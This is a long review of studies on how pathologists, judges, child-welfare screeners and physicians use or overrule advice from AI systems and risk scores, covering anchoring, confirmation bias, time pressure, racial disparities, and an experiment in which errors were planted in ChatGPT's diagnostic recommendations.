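Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) often estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell would be more accurate but would take too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree. The estimate is hard partly because the percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover, and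 the cells vary greatly in size.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 specialists, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. They worked alone first, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds each for half of the images and no time limit for the others. The estimates came from a real AI system trained on only one of the three image collections used in the test. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

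| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second limit | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The estimates were significantly more accurate with the AI. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone worked alone first and nobody judged the images a second time without advice.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true figure, 25% being the share that one common method of DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the specialist had switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so about 7% of the assisted estimates were negative consultations.

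By this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good, although the difference between 38 and 29 could easily be chance. This is compatible with the fall in average error, because moving an estimate from 70% to 55% when the truth is 50% makes it much more accurate without moving it across the line, while a small move near the line can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who judges an image at 23% one day might say 28% two weeks later without any advice.

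### How much weight the advice received

In Rosbach and colleagues' model of the final estimates, the specialist's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's number 0.44. They describe this as moderate anchoring, but giving the two nearly equal weight was sensible, because the AI was closer to the truth than the first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234.

The specialists also seemed able to tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's number a weight of 0.74 when it was more accurate than their own estimate and 0.30 when it was less accurate. The lower weight was still well above zero, so bad advice appeared to pull them away from better estimates.

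These weights probably exaggerate the AI's influence. Suppose the true figure is 40%, a pathologist carelessly says 55%, and the AI's number is 42%. Two weeks later, the pathologist looks more carefully and says 45% without looking at the AI's number. The estimate has moved 10 of the 13 points towards that number, which would look like heavy reliance. Second looks tend to correct accidental errors, which brings estimates closer to any advice that is roughly right. This would also make people seem to follow accurate advice more than inaccurate advice. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the movement to subtract.

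More experienced specialists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.06 lower with each step up. But the lowest band had only two people, and the highest had 15. The analysis also combined good and bad advice, so the experienced specialists may have avoided some of the AI's errors, ignored some of its correct estimates, or both.

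### Why hurried errors were larger but no more common

The time limit did not change the number of negative consultations, which was 19 out of 280 estimates in each condition. But the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on the AI, whose weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the limit.

Suppose, for example, that the true figure and the pathologist's first estimate are both 20%, and the AI's number is 60%. With a weight of 0.41 on the advice, the final estimate is about 36%. With the hurried weight of 0.48, it is about 39%. Both estimates are on the wrong side of 25%, so each counts as one negative consultation, but the hurried one is further from the truth.

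The difference in this example is only about three points, but the observed difference was more than eight. For a 0.07 increase in the weight to add eight points, the advice would have to be about 120 points away from the first estimate, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. Greater reliance can therefore explain the whole difference only if it rose far more in these cases than it did on average.

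Chance is a more likely explanation for much of the difference. The errors varied widely, and with only 19 cases in each group, the standard error of the difference is roughly six points. The researchers reported the two averages without a statistical test. The equal counts are just as uncertain, since 19 cases are too few to rule out a moderate rise in frequency. The time limit had a clearer effect on overall reliance than on the size or number of these errors.

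### Advice that repeats a mistake

The specialists were more confident with the AI than without it. That confidence is misplaced in cases of false confirmation, where the AI makes the same mistake as the person. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for false confirmation in what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

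The researchers selected cases in which the specialist's estimate was off by more than five points both alone and with the AI. In 78 of these, the AI's number was within 15 points of the specialist's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, the AI's number was more than 15 points from the first estimate.

| | Close advice, wrong in the same direction | Distant advice |
|---|---|---|
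| Weight of the AI's number | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the specialists showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The specialists adopted wrong advice more readily when it resembled their own error, and they felt more confident in the result.

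The evidence for the difference in weights is weak. When the AI's number is close to the first estimate, it is hard to tell which of them the final estimate followed, and the standard error of the 0.60 is 0.17. The way the researchers selected cases could also have created the difference. They included cases with distant advice, whether it was right or wrong, only if the final estimate was wrong. This excluded anyone who followed correct distant advice all the way but kept those who followed the close, wrong advice.

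The difference in confidence is larger, but an image on which a person and an AI system roughly agree may just look clearer. A better test is to make the AI agree or disagree regardless of the case. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues did this in *What's the Difference?* (2026) with 81 people recruited through the researchers' own networks or at an event. Each participant read descriptions of eight fictional patients and chose one of three diagnoses for each. A recorded voice, supposedly an AI system's, then supported their choice in half of the cases and contradicted it in the rest. Confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement.

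Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the voice contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. The gap alone does not show bias, since someone who has just been told they are right has no reason to switch. Participants did not ignore unwelcome advice either, since they accepted it almost half the time. The rise in confidence would be reasonable if the system's agreement were evidence about the patient. In this experiment it was not, but participants had no way of knowing that.

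False confirmation may account for many of the errors that remain after people receive advice. Rosbach and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rikard Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. These errors don't count as negative consultations, because the doctors were wrong before they saw the advice. The AI's agreement is still harmful because it gives a doctor who might have doubted the diagnosis, or asked a colleague, a reason not to.

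### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose a pathologist and an AI system each judge correctly in 80 of 100 cases whether a sample has enough tumour cells. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make mistakes on the same samples.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| They disagree | 32 | 10 |
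| Share of agreed answers that are right | 94% | 83% |

If the pathologist and the software make independent errors, their agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right. They agree in 68 cases and are right in 64 of them. In the last column, poor staining or an unusual tissue misleads both in 15 cases. They agree more often there, in 90 cases, but an agreed answer is only slightly more reliable than the pathologist's own judgement.

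A pathologist who assumes that the AI's errors are independent of their own will be 94% sure of all 90 agreed answers, and 15 of them will be wrong. Suppose this pathologist counts the cells whenever they are less than 90% sure. Working alone, they would be 80% sure of each answer, so they would count every sample and find the mistakes. With the AI, they would skip the count for the 90 agreed answers and miss 15 mistakes. The advice would make the result worse even though the AI is as accurate as the pathologist. Shared errors would also go undetected under the arrangement that Berger and colleagues proposed, in which an answer is accepted whenever a person and an AI system reach it separately.

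In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating an AI's recommendation as independent of one's own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. Their work is a mathematical model, so it shows the consequences of the mistake but not how often people make it. In the model, the effect of advice depends on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows and how badly the person uses the advice. When the AI adds little, the harm from misuse can outweigh the benefit.

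There is some evidence that people make this mistake. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same image. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted opinions that agreed only because they were redundant, and discounted independent opinions that conflicted.

### Machines that make human mistakes

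Advice is less useful when it makes the same errors as the people it advises, but it may also be more persuasive. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested this in experiments with 901 online participants. They first asked 305 people to judge whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. This showed which cases people usually got wrong.

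The researchers then built artificial advisers that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. "Human-like" advisers were wrong on the cases people found hardest, and "complementary" advisers were wrong on the cases people found easiest. Another 596 people each answered 50 questions, giving one answer before seeing the adviser's and one after. For the first 25 questions, they also learned whether they and the adviser had been right.

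| | Human-like adviser | Complementary adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser disagreed with the first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Participant switched after disagreement | 43% | 26% |
| Switched when the adviser was right (estimate) | 47% | 36% |
| Switched when the adviser was wrong (estimate) | 34% | 12% |
| Switched to the adviser's answer, as a share of all answers | 11% | 15% |

Participants rated the human-like adviser as more useful, more predictable and more accurate than the complementary one, although the two were equally accurate. They were also more likely to change their answer when the human-like adviser disagreed with them. But the complementary adviser disagreed more than twice as often, so it changed more answers overall, and it improved accuracy slightly more.

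Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that human-like mistakes seem less serious and so damage trust less. That fits the ratings, but the switching may have a simpler cause. When the complementary adviser was wrong, most people found the question easy, so they had good reason to keep their answer. When the human-like adviser correctly contradicted someone, that person had usually got an easy question wrong and could see the mistake once it was pointed out. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to give people the same advice on the same question from advisers with different records.

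Similarity did not help in an experiment about exploration, the choice between trying something new and sticking with what has worked. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, had 600 people choose among ten boxes that gave different numbers of points on average. Participants had 70 choices to collect as many points as they could, first alone and later, in three of the four groups, with an algorithm's recommendations. One algorithm favoured boxes that had already given many points, one favoured boxes it had little information about, and one was in between.

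People were no more willing to follow an algorithm that explored as much as they did. They tended to follow one that explored less. Their choices matched the recommendations of the algorithm that explored least about 57 times in 70, and those of the one that explored most about 35 times, although both performed equally well in simulations. Bao and colleagues suggest that people took consistency as a sign of expertise. People's choices are also more likely to match an algorithm that keeps recommending the same good box, even if they ignore its advice, but the researchers reached the same conclusion with a model designed to separate following advice from having similar preferences.

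The two experiments measured different things. An adviser that shares someone's blind spots gives answers that look right to that person, but one that shares their taste for exploration may still recommend a box they would not have picked. Sharing a person's reasons may matter too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 121 people chose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The most popular adviser (40%) appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite of the decision they seemed to favour. However, the researchers inferred that preference from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have wanted the "opposite" decision.

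### Conflicting results on time pressure

Rosbach's specialists relied more on advice when they were hurried, and some other experiments had similar results. In 2022 Charvi Rastogi and colleagues asked people to predict students' performance with an AI's help. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants given 25 seconds disagreed with wrong predictions more often than those given 10. In a 2008 experiment by Stephen Rice and colleagues, people also depended more on automation when time was short.

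Other studies of time pressure had different results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which people relied less on a decision aid under time pressure, and a study of shoppers' price judgements in which time pressure did not affect anchoring. Shimabukuro (2026) describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which accurate AI answers made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while wrong answers reduced accuracy with or without time pressure.

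The studies conflict partly because they measure different outcomes. A hurried person who relies on an accurate system may get more answers right overall and still copy more of its mistakes. In Rosbach's experiment, the time limit added 1.7 points to the average error without AI and 0.5 with it, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. Rastogi's result implies that extra time improves accuracy only if people do not also use it to reject correct predictions.

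Relying more on advice can also be the right response to a time limit. Without AI, the specialists' average error was about 13% larger when they had ten seconds. The AI was as accurate as before, so it made sense to give its number more weight. If precision is inversely proportional to the square of the error, someone who gave the advice a weight of 0.41 without a limit should give it about 0.47 with one. The estimated weight under the limit was 0.48.

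Some of the apparent rise may be a statistical artefact rather than a change in behaviour. Judging by the design, each image probably had the same time limit in both rounds, so pathologists who were hurried on their second estimate had also been hurried on their first. A rough first estimate predicts the second less well, and a statistical model may then give more weight to the AI's number.

The companion paper measured how much further a final estimate was from the AI's number when that number was further from the first estimate. This link was weaker under the time limit, which the paper interpreted as less confirmation bias. The researchers had expected the opposite, partly because, in one experiment, hurried criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs. But a weaker link isn't necessarily less confirmation bias, because people who rely more on all advice, near or far, will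 also show a weaker link without being any more open-minded.

The effect of a time limit may also depend on what people have in front of them. The specialists in Rosbach's study had the AI's number on the screen and had probably forgotten their first estimate from two weeks earlier, so the quickest answer was to stay near the AI's number. Someone who has just recorded their own judgement can answer fastest by repeating it, so a time limit could make them ignore the advice. Hurry could also reduce reliance on advice that takes time to read, such as a long written explanation. None of these experiments varied both the time limit and the order of advice and judgement in a way that would settle this.

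The limits were also artificial. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the image and the AI's output blurred after 7.5 of the ten seconds, although people could still answer after the countdown ended. The researchers based the limit on the average speed of the fastest person in a pilot test, so most participants were probably working faster than normal. In a real laboratory, the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting, and perhaps from tiredness over a shift. A pathologist with 40 samples left can hurry through the clear ones and save time for the doubtful ones, which a countdown on every image does not allow.

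## Bail judges and child-welfare screeners who can overrule a score

In most of the experiments described so far, no real patient or defendant depended on the answer. Judges and child-welfare staff in parts of the United States have used risk scores in real cases for years, and they often overrule them. Their decisions to overrule are harder to check than a diagnosis because the scores predict what someone will do, and the decision can remove the chance to find out. A defendant in jail, for example, cannot miss a court date. These officials also answer to the public, so they may follow or ignore a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

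### Adding a recommendation to a score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant before trial. The judge may require money, and defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. In Kentucky, a court officer describes the case to the judge by phone, and the judge decides within minutes. From March 2011, the officers used a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points for things like a pending case or a missed court date. They could tell the judge whether the total meant low risk (0–5), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14–24), but they did not give the total itself.

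In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to separate the effect of recommending a decision from the effect of predicting risk. The risk checklist stayed the same, so the new recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations influence judges only by informing them about risk.

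Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Albright then looked at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it. Part of this gap came from the "moderate" label itself and from a difference in previous felony convictions, both of which existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves about 6.2 points for the recommendation, compared with a rate of 16% just above the line.

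The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points in marginal cases, or 30 to 40%.

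Judges also became more lenient towards people who had no points and were accused of minor offences. The share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%, although judges could easily see without a label that these people were low risk.

### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges could expect for a mistake. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public can blame the judge, but nobody can tell whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well. This gives Kentucky's elected judges a reason to be harsh. Once the law recommends release, they can pass some of the blame to the legislature.

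A harsh recommendation should have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignores it takes a greater personal risk. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a defendant on low bail went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment.

Following a score to avoid blame differs from automation bias, because someone can check the advice, doubt it and still follow it for protection, as two radiologists in the brain-scan experiment said they would. Accountability made students in the simulated cockpit more careful, but it may not do the same for a judge who fears public blame and sees following the recommendation as the best defence.

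The Kentucky results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. They show that judges responded to something other than new information about risk. Some may have felt a duty to follow the law, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would have to keep the recommendation the same and vary who takes the blame.

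Judges also continued to overrule the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. The rise in releases was probably smaller than the rise in lenient bail because many defendants who no longer had to pay would otherwise have found the money and been released anyway.

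### The same score for Black and white defendants

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) estimated that the law raised the rate for white defendants by 17.5 percentage points, but for Black defendants by only 9.4.

Most of this racial difference arose because some judges responded to the law more than others. When Albright allowed for each judge's response, the difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. They may have expected it to give them less political protection, but they also tended to work in less rural counties, and Albright could not clearly separate the two explanations with the data.

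The Intercept (2020) quotes the researcher Megan Stevenson describing a more direct bias in Kentucky, where judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one. In Albright's 2024 analysis, such differences in how the same judge treats white and Black defendants explain at most a small part of the gap.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen tested for this kind of bias in a laboratory experiment with 554 online participants. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again if released. Some participants also saw a risk score. For each defendant, Green and Chen measured how far seeing the score moved the average estimate towards it, using a measure similar to the weight of advice.

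| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of scores higher than people's unaided estimates | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Participant's estimate was above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Participant's estimate was below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Scores that were lower than the unaided estimates had about the same influence for both races (roughly 0.6). The difference in the first row is not as large as it looks, because the higher scores averaged only about 11 percentage points above the unaided estimates, and this measure is unstable when the gap is small. The higher scores raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance.

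The evidence is stronger that participants departed from the score in different directions. Race did not predict these departures once Green and Chen controlled for other characteristics. Participants went above the score for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and Black defendants had more of these on average. But the score already included that history, so participants were counting the same evidence twice, like the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. This double counting can widen a racial gap even when people apply the same rule to everyone.

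The score made participants more accurate, though they remained less accurate than the score alone. The participants were not judges, so the experiment shows how such a bias can arise but doesn't measure how common it is in court.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The printout showed the defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime, and recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

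In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
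| Judge did not require cash when the tool recommended it | 57% | 48% |

The decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases even when the judge had not seen it, so in cases where the judge did see it, most of the matching decisions would probably have been the same anyway. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. It barely changed how often the judge required cash bail, but it affected which defendants had to pay.

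Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of decision as errors: releasing on a promise someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happens in the two groups. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released on a promise. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one group, the judge must have required cash from more of them in that group.

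By this method, the recommendations did not change the judge's overall error rate. The judge agreed with them more often after seeing them, so the extra agreement must have included about as many harmful changes as helpful ones. Always following the tool would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people.

Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, with little effect on racial differences. These are interim results from one county, and a modest benefit remains possible.

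Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this trial and other research on criminal courts. They conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The first conclusion is better supported. A small average effect shows that judges do not follow every recommendation, but they may still follow some they should reject.

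### The judges whose overrides helped

An average can also hide large differences between judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They asked whether judges who overruled the tool predicted misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) better than the tool did.

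They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit misconduct. If only 12 would have committed misconduct had the judge released the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores, the judge's overrides made the decisions worse. Because the release rates match, the comparison measures how well judges choose whom to release, regardless of whether they are more lenient or stricter than the tool.

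The algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released far more people than others. So the researchers used the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if every defendant below a given score had gone free.

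On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62, so the 10% who did better than the algorithm were about six people.

The better and worse judges overruled the tool about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants. They also had similar amounts of experience, although the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seemed to differ mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

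Court records pointed in the same direction. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which says little about risk, and too little to aggravating factors that court officers had noted. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. (Research on parole judges asks whether fatigue is another irrelevant influence.)

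The Dane County trial, where the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, tested the recommendations as issued, including how often they called for cash bail. Angelova and colleagues tested only how well the tool ranked defendants. The results may not conflict, because a tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often. The studies also covered different tools, places and judges.

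### Hotline workers and a faulty score

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another report. When the predicted risk of removal was very high, the system labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

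A software fault then created an accidental experiment by replacing some of the information in the records with zeros, so workers saw the wrong score for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. These extra investigations appear to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

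The child-welfare screeners treated families with the same displayed score differently, which is good evidence against the claim that people defer blindly to automated advice. But the score did influence them. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

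The results do not show that workers noticed the errors. Workers who listened to the call, read the records and gave the score only some weight would produce the same pattern without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still see the correct records and had learned to do the job without a score. Staff who have always worked with a score may cope less well when it is wrong.

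Overrides may also have made decisions fairer in Allegheny County. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overruling them. In Kentucky, however, judges' discretion widened a racial gap.

### When an override is a mistake

Predictive accuracy is a fair test of an override only if the person and the tool have the same goal. The bail decisions that Angelova and colleagues studied nearly meet this condition, because judges there are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also found similar results across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges were simply pursuing other goals.

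Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of serious crimes, partly to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety.

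Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they tend to receive high scores. But judges have long been lenient with them because they consider young people less to blame. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac warn that researchers who ignore this conflict may mistake deliberate leniency for poor prediction. In their simulations, following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

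A researcher cannot infer what a judge predicted from a decision that also served other goals, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. But judges who systematically depart from a tool's advice are not necessarily justified in doing so. According to their review, Virginia's judges were also more lenient than the tool towards people who were married or employed, and harsher towards Black defendants. There is a recognised legal reason for leniency towards the young, but none for harshness towards Black defendants.

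Virginia's judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Something similar may have happened in Kentucky. Green and Chen cite an earlier study which found that release without payment rose only slightly after the 2011 law and then fell back towards its old level. Judges may have concluded that the recommendations did not reflect their priorities, so any such decline is not necessarily the algorithm aversion found in forecasting experiments.

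A recommendation also includes a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky recommended lenient bail for everyone with fewer than 14 points. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have recommended it as often as judges were already granting it. A judge who required money bail from someone with 10 points might have agreed with the prediction and disagreed only about whether that risk justified jail. Better predictions would not resolve that disagreement. Nor could someone reviewing the case detect it from a recorded reason such as "flight risk".

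## Physicians and lay people consulting chatbots

Bail judges receive a risk score whether or not they want it, and the score addresses a single question chosen by its designers. Chatbot users instead decide when to seek advice and what to ask, and the answers usually include reasons. Researchers have begun to test what physicians and members of the public do when a chatbot is wrong.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

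Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, ran a trial with 44 physicians working in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could use their normal reference sources and could also read a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each patient. Half the physicians could see the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six.

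According to the registration of *Trust or Verify?*, the score for each case covered the physician's three most likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the proposed next steps. Physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results.

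| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician reports.

The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. If 70% of the physicians in the group with errors read the flawed advice, and the errors had no effect on the other 30%, the loss among those who read it would be about 40 points. Scores also varied more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), which suggests that the flawed advice made some answers much worse and did not affect others.

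The trial does not show whether these physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because both groups had it. Even advice that was wrong half the time helped slightly if physicians working alone would have scored 70%, but it did harm if they would have scored 80%. The trial also does not show what the course achieved, since everyone had taken it. The course clearly did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, which fits the cockpit experiments, where training reduced some errors but left many.

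### Bad information or bias towards machines

The 14-point difference is not evidence that the physicians trusted ChatGPT more than they would have trusted a person. A confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague might have lowered their scores just as much.

Still, a physician who follows ChatGPT without checking shows automation bias, even if they would defer equally to a consultant. The trial doesn't show whether the physicians checked, because the scores reflect only their answers. Some may have checked a flawed claim, found the case ambiguous and kept the claim anyway.

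A control group could settle the question about machines. Other physicians would receive the same recommendations, with and without the same errors, but labelled as a colleague's. The researchers could then calculate

$$\text{machine-specific loss} = (R_{\text{AI}} - W_{\text{AI}}) - (R_{\text{colleague}} - W_{\text{colleague}})$$

where *R* is the average score with unaltered advice and *W* the average score with flawed advice. If the errors cost 14 points under either label, the machine-specific loss is zero. If they cost 14 points under ChatGPT's name and nine under a colleague's, it is five. A further group with no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none, and a log of the sources each physician opened would show who had checked.

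A result near zero would not be surprising, because in the aircraft experiments, which labelled advisers as human or AI, neither the cadets nor the public treated the two very differently. The practical problem would remain, since the patient is no better off if the physician would have believed the same advice from a colleague.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the recommendations contained planted errors for every physician. One randomly chosen group also received a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose.

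The nudge included a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. It also showed a confidence rating for the particular recommendation, with a coloured light. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour.

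| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
| Orange | Above that level but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged across cases with right and wrong advice. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it also made physicians doubt right advice, the gain when the advice was wrong must have been larger.

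The distinction matters because half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than a physician should expect from a tool worth using. If a nudge added 20 points when the advice was wrong and took away 5 when it was right, the average gain with half the advice wrong would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. With one recommendation in ten wrong, the same nudge would lower the average by 2.5 points. The signals may also have left physicians less time for the patients, because the plan gave both groups about 75 minutes for the whole session.

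Besides making physicians pay attention, the light gave them a second opinion, which was probably unusually good because the errors were planted. A language model can easily find a mistake that a researcher has inserted into a sensible recommendation. Mistakes that the models make themselves are harder for them to detect, particularly when one of the judges is the same model that wrote the advice. If all three make the same mistake, the light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis and give the physician more reason to believe it.

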